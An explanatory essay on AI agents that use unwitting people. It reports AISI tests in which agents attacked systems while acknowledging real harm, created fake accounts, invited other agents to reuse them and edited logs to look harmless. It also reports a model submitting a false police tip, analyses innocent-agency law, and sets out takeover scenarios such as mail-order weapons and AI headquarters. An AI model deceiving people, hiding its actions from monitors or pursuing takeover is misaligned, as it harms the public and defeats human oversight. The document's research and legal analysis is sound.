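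One weakness of these reruns is that they were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as fictional was, in a sense, correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. But when asked, Mythos 5 said that real people would be harmed, and it attacked anyway. Anthropic got a similar result with a transcript from one of its own cybersecurity tests. After changes that made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still took offensive actions.

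Six of the seven models in the reruns frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often noticed that someone might be testing its alignment. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between the models' answers and their actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

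Many of the reruns that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

Someone can read an AI agent's plan in its records and still not recognize it as a concern. In the sealed-bid example, the manager could have found the three jobs and the reason for them in the agent's records. Mythos 5's records also contained the plan, but its targets appeared there as characters in an exercise. A reader who accepted that description would have seen nothing to worry about, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that automated monitors could make the same mistake.

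### Invented helpers instead of hired ones

The plan at GitHub depended on a maintainer accepting a bug fix without knowing the whole plan. Maintainers routinely accept bug fixes, but none accepted this one. The outside user did run the malicious code, but only because they suspected that it was harmful.

The AI agent asked two maintainers for the same decision. It did not coordinate several people with different jobs, like the photographer, the caller and the script reader in the sealed-bid example. It had made up the accounts that helped it. One AI agent in the tests also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other AI agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later AI agents found and used those accounts.

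A planner may have little reason to hire anyone for work that happens entirely online, because an invented reviewer costs nothing and a hired one might ask what the review is for. The AI agent still needed a real maintainer to accept the code, and the attack failed at that step. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

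The AI agent came up with the deception itself while pursuing a goal that AISI had set. This resembles the version of the sealed-bid example in which the manager asks only to win the auction cheaply, except that AISI had asked for a cyberattack on a simulated network. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. That probably encouraged it to look elsewhere, but it did the same in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

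In four incidents during Anthropic's own tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems. These incidents are less relevant here because the models attacked systems and did not try to work through people. Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with others or conceal what it had done. The AI agent at AISI, by contrast, edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

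### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, a week before the first of AISI's incidents, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The form indicated that the sender might know something about one of the murders, but Claude knew nothing about it.

*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model randomly selected web pages and told it to think up example tasks and carry them out. Completing the form is an obvious task to choose on a page built around one, but the harm came from submitting it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a second case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

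The police learned where the tip had come from only on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, 81 days after Claude sent it (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the Associated Press. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, stresses that the model posed as a person with possible knowledge of the case.

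Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, along with running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that all four had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

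The judgement about impact seems fair, since the tip was classed as spam and probably took little or no detective time. A more detailed tip might have done more damage, because a detective who followed it up would have spent hours on a false lead without knowing that a language model had invented the tip as an exercise.

That detective would have been working in ignorance, but not as part of anyone's plan. Claude's task ended when it sent the form, and it was not trying to mislead the investigation or get the police to do something for it. No user wanted the tip either, so the incident involved no coordination.

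The tip draws attention to a way of setting people to work without a marketplace or payment. Police forces, councils and emergency services employ staff to deal with whatever the public sends them. A worker on RentAHuman can ignore an odd listing or decide that the errand isn't worth the fee, but an official may have a duty to look into an odd report.

### Businesses with an AI in charge

AI agents that run businesses coordinate several people, which did not happen in either July incident. The agent Luna does this at Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, and an AI also manages the laundromat that RentAHuman has supplied with workers.

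These businesses also have an overall plan, but Luna's is to run a profitable shop, which the staff can see. Luna's silence about being an AI could affect whether someone wants the job, but it does not hide the purpose of the work.

Andon Labs legally employs the staff, so they can also ask a person there about any instruction they doubt. A stranger who accepts one errand from an account they know only by its display name has no comparable person to ask.

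An AI manager with a harmful purpose would start with an advantage over an AI that hires strangers for single errands. A shop assistant asked to photograph the street or ring another business would probably assume the task had something to do with the shop. Andon Labs could discover a harmful plan by reading all of Luna's instructions to the staff together.

### What would bring a complete case to light

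The AI Incident Database, which groups published reports of harm or near-harm from AI by event, includes the AISI incident. One report listed there describes an AI agent "creating fake online identities" to gain access to secure systems. Someone looking for cases in which an AI agent used people could easily overlook that description, because it omits the maintainers whom the fake identities were meant to fool.

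A complete case would be even harder to find. The AISI attack was recorded because security staff noticed strange traffic and could then read everything the AI agent had done. Police in Philadelphia had the tip for almost twelve weeks without knowing that it came from an AI, until Anthropic told them. A plan divided into errands would enter a database only if someone had already connected the errands, so a lack of entries would be weak evidence that no such plan had been carried out.

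Developers are beginning to look for related behaviour in their own systems. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic lists "steering a human coworker" among the ways a model might pursue its own aims against a user's instructions. It also mentions an AI agent "coaching a human proxy" and wants developers to be able to measure such failures. These measurements could reveal when an AI agent is manipulating the people it works with.

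## Who is guilty when the person who acts is innocent

Since at least 1575, English courts have convicted people of crimes that unwitting helpers carried out for them. Under this rule, called *innocent agency*, someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime counts as its perpetrator. The helper is not guilty, usually because they lack the *guilty mind* (the intention, knowledge or recklessness) that the crime requires. Some helpers are not guilty because they are insane or too young for criminal responsibility.

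The rule works well when a person has planned the crime, but it fails when an AI agent has made the plan and no human wanted the harm, because a court cannot convict software.

### Two poisonings and *Cogan and Leak*

*The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) describes how a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple in 1575. She ate a little and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse laudanum (a solution of opium) and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and put it away. The nurse's young son later gave the baby a fatal dose, and the court convicted the mother of murder.

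Michael was guilty even though she had never asked the boy to do anything, because she had sent the poison in order to kill and it did. A planner therefore does not escape guilt by losing track of who carries out the final step. The same would apply to a user who never learns whom an AI agent has hired.

*Cogan and Leak*, decided in 1975 and reported in 1976, was a harder case. Leak knew that his wife did not consent when he persuaded his drunk friend Cogan to have sex with her. Cogan said he believed that she did consent. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, Cogan was convicted of rape at trial because his belief was unreasonable, and Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting him.

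The House of Lords had meanwhile ruled that a genuine belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable. (English law now requires the belief to be reasonable.) The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction but upheld Leak's. According to the case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the court reasoned that Leak had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose". The judges added that they could have treated Leak as the perpetrator, although English law at the time did not recognise rape by a husband living with his wife.

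### Alldridge's objection

Alldridge agrees that Leak and the poisoners were guilty but thinks innocent agency is the wrong explanation. Murder is defined by its result. Michael sent the poison that killed her baby, so a court can call her a murderer without pretending that she gave the dose. Rape, theft and burglary are defined by an act, and a planner who stays at home has not done that act, so a charge that says otherwise is untrue. Alldridge argues that courts should convict people only of what they did, even when they plainly deserve punishment.

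Timing is another difficulty. In *Oliver Twist*, Fagin sends out children to steal handkerchiefs, some of them too young for a court to convict. Theft requires dishonest intent at the moment of taking, when Fagin may be asleep. If a court looks instead at what Fagin intended when he sent the children out, it is applying the test it normally applies to an accomplice.

In *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, Alldridge (1992) would treat planners like Fagin and Leak as accomplices, because a wrongful act took place and the excuse belongs only to the person who committed it. On this account, judges needed innocent agency only because the common law refused to convict an accomplice unless somebody else was guilty as the perpetrator. The planner would usually face the same maximum sentence whether convicted as an accomplice or as the perpetrator. Alldridge defended this position against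 the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who compared the innocent helper to a puppet.

The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) lists innocent agency among the problems in English law. According to a summary held by NCJRS, an American criminal justice library, the Commission proposed replacing the judge-made doctrine with a statutory rule. Parliament has not enacted that rule.

### How statutes put the rule

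Other legal systems have written the rule down. The table includes the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

| Law | Who counts as a perpetrator | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | Someone who has the guilty mind for every part of the crime and procures conduct that would have been a crime if they had done it | Excludes people who could not have committed the crime in person |
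| United States Code, title 18, section 2(b) | Someone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they or another person did it | Does not say that a person has to do the act |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06 | Someone who has the guilty mind for the crime and causes an innocent or irresponsible person to act | Usually includes people who could not have committed the crime in person |
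| German Penal Code, section 25 | Someone who commits the crime through another | Puts this on the same footing as committing it oneself |
| Rome Statute, article 25(3)(a) | Someone who commits the crime through another person | Applies whether or not the other person is criminally responsible |

These differences can decide a case. *11.3 Innocent agency*, the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the section, explains that Leak would not have been guilty under it, because the law of the time would not have counted the act as rape if he had done it himself. Someone who forces an official to abuse their office is also not guilty under the section unless they are an official too. A court applying the Model Penal Code would usually convict in such a case.

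In the Australian section, to "procure" something means to bring it about intentionally. In the guide's example, a passenger who secretly adds alcohol to a driver's glass procures the driver's offence, while a passenger who openly plies the driver with drinks helps the driver to commit it.

Australian prosecutors have to prove only that the planner procured the helper's conduct, not that the helper was innocent. This would be useful in a case like the killing of Kim Jong-nam, where no court settled what the two women knew.

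### Two managers and one telephone call

The script reader in the sealed-bid example obtains a rival's price by reading out a false script. Under a law like England's Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to dishonestly make a false statement to gain money or property. The script reader believes the script, so they are not dishonest and have not committed fraud.

Whether anyone else has committed fraud depends on what the manager intended. A dishonest manager wanted somebody to trick the rival, while an unsuspecting one asked only to win the auction cheaply. The table applies the Australian version of the rule to both managers.

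| What a prosecutor must prove | Dishonest manager | Unsuspecting manager |
|---|---|---|
| The call would have been fraud if the manager had made it with a guilty mind | Yes | Yes |
| The manager intentionally brought the call about | Yes, through the AI agent | No, they only set events in motion |
| The manager knew the script was false and meant to profit from it | Yes | No |
| Result | Guilty as the perpetrator | Not guilty |

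Using an AI agent as an intermediary does not give the dishonest manager a defence. Michael's poison also passed through someone she had not chosen, and a court can treat the AI agent as the manager's means of arranging the call. It is also no defence that the manager did not write the script, if they wanted a script of that kind.

Unlike the script reader, the photographer and the worker who rings about free appointments are not innocent agents in the strict sense, because what they do is lawful and is not part of the fraud itself. Most of the errands in Krook's terrorism example, such as buying tickets to a sporting event, are also lawful and not part of the attack itself. A prosecutor would normally charge the planner with preparing the attack, and would not need to treat the ticket purchase as the planner's own act.

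Some workers know that they are doing something wrong but not how serious the whole plan is. Alldridge discusses *Richards* (1973), in which a woman had two men beat up her husband. She wanted him badly hurt, but the men did less harm and were guilty only of a lesser offence. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs. English law has since changed, and a person who procures an act can now be guilty of a more serious crime than the person who carries it out, according to vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law*. A manager who planned a large fraud could therefore be guilty of it even if the script reader thought they were telling a small lie for a market survey.

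### When nobody has the guilty mind

In the unsuspecting manager's case, the planner is the AI agent, which current law treats as property and not as a legal person.

Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied "That's very wise". In December 2021, police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook places this at Buckingham Palace). Krook points out that a human who had encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accomplice, because English courts require very little encouragement. Chail went to prison, but the court had no way to convict the chatbot.

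A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of liability. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for learning machines whose behaviour their makers could neither predict nor fully control. Krook applies it to AI agents that hire people. The introduction to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* names three scenarios:

- An AI agent turns a lawful instruction into a crime.
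- The user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they wanted.
- A user sets a team of AI agents to work, and these hire people in turn.

The analysis later adds a user who openly wants a crime committed and a group of users who each contribute instructions. It finds the team of AI agents especially difficult. Each additional agent further separates the user's instructions from the worker's task, and workers hired by different branches of the team may know as little about one another as members of separate terrorist cells.

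Krook then considers the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker in each of the five scenarios, which makes 20 outcomes. Only the user who wants a crime is clearly liable. Ten outcomes depend on facts such as what the person knew, and in the other nine the party is not liable.

This count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable under present law whatever the facts. Another is the anonymous user, who may be guilty but hard to find, and a new criminal offence would not solve that problem of evidence. A victim also needs only one liable person in each scenario, not four.

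Krook warns that if the user is anonymous and the police can't identify anyone else, they may have a strong incentive to blame the worker. Something similar happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, the driver's job was to watch the road, and an unwitting worker has no comparable duty to supervise the plan.

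### Corrections to Krook's account of the law

Some of Krook's summaries of English law are wrong. An appeal court quashed Cogan's conviction, and Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting. Krook writes that Cogan was never charged and that the court found Leak guilty as the perpetrator. This does not weaken the argument, since the case still shows that an instigator can be guilty when the person who acted is not.

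Krook makes a more important mistake about foresight by relying on a rule from *Chan Wing-siu* (1985) that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Krook says that, under this rule, a user who intends one crime may be liable for a larger one they foresaw as possible. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that someone intended to assist or encourage the further crime. A user who merely realised that an AI agent might go further is therefore harder to convict than Krook suggests. It is also doubtful that these rules apply to a user and an AI agent at all, because judges developed them for partners who can both commit crimes.

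Krook also says that people who help with a planned robbery are immune if the robbery never happens, unless they encouraged it. Since the Serious Crime Act 2007, however, helping can be an offence even if the crime never takes place, which narrows this gap in liability for helpers who know what they are helping with.

### Strict liability for users and workers

Krook proposes closing the gap with *strict liability*, which means liability without proof of a guilty mind. Users and workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and deliberately getting past an AI system's safeguards would become a crime. Developers would be strictly liable for harms that threaten society as a whole.

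Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under the UK's Animals Act 1971. Under the Act, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does even if it has always been gentle, while the keeper of an ordinary species, such as a dog, is generally liable only if they knew about the trait that made it dangerous. If AI agents are like tigers, the unsuspecting manager is liable, but if they are like dogs, the manager is liable only if they knew that this AI agent tended to deceive people. The Act makes keepers pay compensation but does not make them criminals, so it is a better model for civil law than for criminal law.

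Strict liability is much harder to defend for workers. As Krook acknowledges, English law requires an accomplice to know at least the essential facts of the crime. Dropping that requirement could make the script reader guilty of fraud for believing a script that seemed ordinary. It would also do little to prevent such calls, because workers cannot avoid a crime they have no way of noticing. Krook more modestly suggests requiring workers to take reasonable care, for example before accepting a huge transfer of money. This would make money mules liable if they ignored obvious warnings, but would not make the photographer liable.

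Krook rejects punishing the AI agent itself. If a court banned one copy, the user could open a new chat window, and a penalty for the whole model would also fall on every copy that had done nothing wrong. One proposal Krook discusses would register all of a user's AI agents as a kind of company, with money that a court could take away. Krook thinks this would help with accountability, but that rules about users would still be necessary.

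For developers, Krook draws on an Australian approach that finds a company's state of mind in its systems and policies. A company that released an AI agent without testing it could be reckless even if no single employee was. A court would not need to identify one engineer who foresaw the crime, but it would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

### Recklessness and wilful blindness

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay think existing law can do much to assign responsibility in these cases without treating an AI system as a person. They argue that legal intent has never simply meant what someone was thinking. Courts infer it from behaviour and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would similarly trace an AI system's conduct to the people and companies that deployed it.

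In criminal law, Gervais and Nay rely mainly on recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The question is then whether someone knew the risk when they put the AI agent to work, even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. In two experiments they ran, AI agents kept pursuing a goal through repeated failures and used deception in negotiations. They argue that as such results become widely known, people who deploy AI agents will find it harder to say that a deception surprised them.

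The argument is strongest for companies that test these systems, because recklessness depends on what a person was actually aware of. A manager at a property company may never have read about an AI agent that lied. Recklessness is also enough for only some crimes. It can support a conviction for endangering someone's life, but fraud requires dishonesty, and a manager who carelessly trusted an AI agent was not dishonest. Gervais and Nay suggest new offences for deploying AI systems in ways that create unjustifiable risks, but only in high-risk settings. They accept that civil or regulatory penalties will often be more suitable than criminal ones.

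The law can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. In *United States v Jewell* (1976), a stranger in Mexico offered the defendant $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell knew the car had a secret compartment, which contained marijuana, but chose not to look inside. The appeal court upheld his conviction for knowingly carrying the drug.

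Like many of the jobs in this field, Jewell's errand involved a stranger, a fee and a task that appeared legal. Without the compartment, he might have been an innocent agent. In the Australian guide's example, an importer sends drugs with an unwitting carrier. The importer commits the crime when the carrier enters the country, and the carrier commits no crime.

The doctrine could also apply to a manager who tells an AI agent to "do whatever it takes" and asks not to hear the details. If the agent reported that it was "arranging a confirmation call on the auctioneer's behalf" and the manager deliberately stopped reading at that point, the manager would be at serious risk of being found guilty. A general feeling that something improper might happen would not be enough.

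*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to developers. Under its proposal, a developer would be treated as having known about a danger if the AI system's own logs or risk assessments identified it. That seems fair where the developer receives the logs, but less fair where the system runs on a customer's computer and the developer never sees them.

### Who pays

A victim can win compensation under civil law without anyone being found guilty of a crime. The rival bidder in the example might sue the property company over the lost auction, even if the manager suspected nothing.

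Gervais and Nay rely on the law that governs people who act for others. An employer who gives an employee wide discretion generally bears the risk of how the employee uses it. They argue that the same should hold for a user who gives an AI agent a broad instruction, so the agent's independence would increase the user's exposure to liability. American statutes already bind companies to contracts that their software makes without human review.

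Mukherjee and Chang are more doubtful, because a legal relationship of this kind requires two persons who agree to it, and an AI system cannot agree to anything. They add that the system's independence weakens the control on which an employer's liability traditionally rests. They are right that the old rules do not fit exactly. But those rules exist because whoever benefits from delegating work should bear its risks, and that reason applies just as well to the property company.

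They propose a way to organise the evidence. A court would draw a diagram of the people, companies and AI systems involved and weigh how much each contributed. It would examine three features of the AI system: the goals it pursued, as a stand-in for intent; the consequences it could predict, as a stand-in for foresight; and its safeguards, as a measure of the care taken in building it.

In the sealed-bid case, the diagram would connect the developer and the manager to the AI agent, and the AI agent to the three workers. If the manager had defeated strong safeguards to get the script written, the manager would bear most of the responsibility. If the safeguards were known to fail and the manager had given an innocent instruction, the developer would bear most of it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the call, Mukherjee and Chang would find no one at fault, so their method leaves part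 of the gap open on purpose. The method is also better suited to dividing compensation than to proving a crime, because an AI agent's pursuit of a low price does not prove that the manager wanted anyone to lie.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Developers can also face product liability claims. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot, without deciding whether the company was liable.

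The UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since 1 September 2025, would not apply to the property company. A large organisation commits this offence when someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. In this case nobody committed fraud, because the script reader was not dishonest, the manager suspected nothing, and the AI agent is not a person.

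### The AI as the innocent agent

The doctrine can also apply when a person acts through an AI, which then takes the place of the nurse's son. If a user orders an AI agent to steal from bank accounts, the agent carries out the act, but only the user has a guilty mind. Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent for this reason. Gervais and Nay accept the idea for less capable systems that a person uses as an instrument.

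The Model Penal Code and the Rome Statute may not cover someone who acts through an AI agent, because they refer to acting through another person, and an AI agent is not a person. The American federal statute requires only that the defendant caused an act. Often this difference will not matter, because someone who uses a machine to kill is guilty of murder under the ordinary rules.

Alldridge's distinction between acts and results matters again when a crime requires a person to do something with their own body. Alldridge considers a monkey or robot trained to burgle houses and doubts that its owner has "entered" the building. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), a court held that a man who sent his dog onto someone's land had not entered it himself. A legislature can avoid the problem by writing the offence to cover causing an entry.

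A user who commits a crime by having an AI agent hire an unwitting worker cannot use the innocence of either the agent or the worker as a defence.

### Whom people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide who caused a harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies in the UK and the US that tested how ordinary people do this. Participants read short stories in which someone lost money to bank hacking, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. Two of the studies varied who gave the instruction and who chose the illegal method.

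| Story | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| An AI decides by itself to get money by hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking, and they do | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and they choose hacking | 94 | 26 |

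The story in which a user asks only for money is close to the unsuspecting manager's case. People put most of the blame on the AI, the one party a court cannot punish. But they gave the user a blame score of 50 for a harmless instruction, and almost the same score when the AI had also chosen the goal. Many people apparently think a user bears some responsibility just for putting the system to work.

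When an AI gave the order to hack and a person carried it out, participants blamed the person far more than the AI, but the person in the story knew that they were hacking bank accounts. None of the five studies included a worker who did not know what their task was for. In the stories where only one party meant to do wrong, that party received most of the blame, so participants would probably have been lenient towards someone like the script reader.

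Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run the tests. People considered the developer an important cause of the harm in both versions. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

Blame for the user also fell in one study when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user had again asked only for money, but average blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. If jurors react the same way, a user whose instruction passes through several AI agents may seem less responsible than one who gives the same instruction to a single agent.

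## The scenario of an AI that orders its weapon by mail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long used the following scenario to explain how an AI could kill everyone. The AI emails orders to commercial laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to combine what arrives, and the mixture is the first stage of a weapon. Criminal law would be too late in this scenario because it deals with a harm after it has happened.

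This argument relies more heavily on an unwitting participant than the other well-known arguments about AI takeover. The AI starts with an internet connection and no body, and it gains a way to build things when one person runs an errand for it.

### Three versions of the story

Yudkowsky (2008) described the scenario in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI suddenly becomes much smarter than people and designs molecules that assemble into a crude microscopic machine. It orders the molecules online and finds someone it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing them. The crude machine then builds better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI might need about a week, and stressed that this was just one possible route, thought of by a human.

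Yudkowsky (2022) returned to the scenario in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do the full range of human mental work. In MIRI's revised text of the essay, also titled *AGI Ruin*, the helper "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI". The machines spread through the air and strike everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent system could do.

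The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a longer story about an AI named Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises it. Sable secretly copies itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It invents self-reproducing microscopic factories only later. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the pandemic. Almost everyone in this story is unaware of what the AI is doing, whereas the earlier versions required this of one helper. Kraus finds such widespread ignorance implausible in a world that already worries about AI.

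### The premises

The 2022 version depends on seven claims:

1. Developers build an AI that is far better at science than any human, and its goals conflict with human survival.
2. The AI can use the internet and can pay for things.
3. It can design a working microscopic machine from existing knowledge, with few or no experiments.
4. Laboratories fill its orders without realising what the products are for.
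5. It finds a person who combines the products and doesn't report it.
6. The result works, and can build everything the AI needs next without human help.
7. Nobody who could stop the plan notices in time.

Only the AI intends the outcome, so this is an extreme form of the case in which a manager asks just to win an auction cheaply. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI doesn't have to hate anyone to intend it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody around to interfere.

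A helper who accepts a bribe probably suspects that something is wrong, and one who is being blackmailed certainly does. Neither needs to know that the client is an AI, and learning this might not change their mind. To reconsider, they would need to know what the mixture does.

AI agents already have internet access and can pay people, and RentAHuman shows that strangers will accept odd errands. The claims about designing the weapon and about a machine that needs no further help are much more speculative. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of the 2025 book, grants that a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than any human) could probably kill us, but says the book leaves other assumptions undefended.

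Yudkowsky answers doubts about any one premise by saying that an AI whose route was blocked would choose another. This is a fair point about the details, since disproving one plan does not disprove all of them, but it makes the argument hard to test because the alternative routes are unspecified. Whatever the route, an AI without a body would need people or machines it could control, so it still matters what its helpers notice.

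### Karnofsky's many helpers

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that an AI would not need superhuman science to defeat humanity. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, assumes only an AI that can do whatever a remote worker can do. It also assumes that many copies cooperate against people, and leaves why they would do so for later posts.

The argument starts from the difference between how much computation it takes to train an AI and how much it takes to run one. Karnofsky supposes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies, equal in number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year.

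People could still switch off the computers, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies by deception, threats or a sincere promise of better treatment after the takeover. The allies would rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the operation would look to the authorities like a human business. Karnofsky also suggests that people, whether allies or unaware of the plan, could help manufacture robots that the AIs could later take over.

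Some of these helpers would know who they were working for, unlike the person with the parcels. Others might believe they were renting servers for a trading firm. Renting servers is legal and common, so a worker doing it would have less reason to stop than someone mixing unfamiliar substances for a stranger.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, objects that his argument seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of the real world. Governments and companies would meanwhile be competing with one another and watching each other's computers. Karnofsky considers a similar objection, about a balance of power among many AIs, and replies that such a balance would not help people if the AIs sided with each other. His reply depends heavily on the assumption that they would.

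### Whether it could work the first time

People have few chances to catch an AI that needs only one parcel and one helper. If the first machine fails, the AI needs more parcels and more help, which gives people more chances to catch it. Much of the dispute over the mail-order scenario is therefore about how much trial and error the AI would need.

*Contra EY*, posted about a week after Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, argues from the history of technology. The Wright brothers took four years to build their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture. Moderna produced its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine in 45 days, but only because it could build on those decades of work. A microscopic factory would have no comparable work to build on, and until it existed, the AI would need people to carry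 out its experiments.

These timescales are weak evidence about how long an AI would take. Human inventors spend much of their time raising money, coordinating with colleagues and thinking, and an AI could do some of this far faster. The stronger part of the objection is that some information can only come from experiments.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* compares designing microscopic machines to designing circuit boards. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it, and the chips behave predictably. Nobody has a stock of tested parts for microscopic machines, so their designer would rely on many untested parts at once.

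Yudkowsky replies that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold 2 did this well for many proteins. *Contra EY* answers that predicting the shape of one protein is much easier than designing a factory made of proteins, and that AlphaFold could not handle groups of proteins that work together. Later versions can predict many such groups, so that limitation is largely out of date, but predicting a natural shape is still a different task from building a new machine.

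The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement accept that some experiments would be necessary. Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn as much as possible from existing observations, run simulations, and design its technology to work despite the remaining uncertainty. They expect it to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement, adds that such a system could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that physical tests would not slow it down much.

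At that speed, a three-day delivery would give the AI the equivalent of 82 years to think. It could prepare for many possible results, but it would not learn the actual result until the parcel arrived and somebody ran the test. Speed therefore helps more if the AI needs a few very informative experiments than if it needs a long series in which each depends on the last. Nobody knows which kind a microscopic factory would require.

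Skill in mathematics would not settle this either. In the book, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the end of its training. But a computer can check every step of a proof, while someone has to build a new machine to find out whether it works.

### What the helper and the laboratories might notice

Laboratory work also takes practical skill that is hard to convey in writing, such as recognising when a sample looks wrong. A person with no training may spoil the work, but a trained one is more likely to wonder what it is for. An AI could guide a beginner in detail, but this could take hours, giving the beginner time to become curious too.

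The compliance experiments are some evidence that the helper might not ask questions. In Hofling's experiment, almost all the nurses set out to obey a stranger on the telephone. But an outside programmer caught the malicious code that Mythos 5 tried to plant on GitHub. People with relevant skills and the freedom to check may be much harder to use as unwitting helpers.

Laboratories are another obstacle because many suppliers screen orders for dangerous material and check who is buying. Tests with split orders have found gaps in this screening. One remedy would be for suppliers to compare the orders they receive.

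Kraus points out that the obstacles in the Sable story are also places where people could improve their defences. Biology laboratories could tighten their security, and inexpensive AI models could check another AI's emails and working memory for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such measures would hold against an AI much smarter than its guards. The measures should work better against an AI only somewhat more capable than people, which would also need the most experiments.

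### The arithmetic of secrecy

A simple calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose that each step has the same chance *r* of exposing the plan, and that what happens at one step does not affect the others. The chance that a plan with *n* steps stays hidden is then:

(1 − r)^n

If each step carries a 2% risk of exposure, a plan of 50 steps stays hidden with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. For 200 steps, the probability is about 2%.

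| Risk at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
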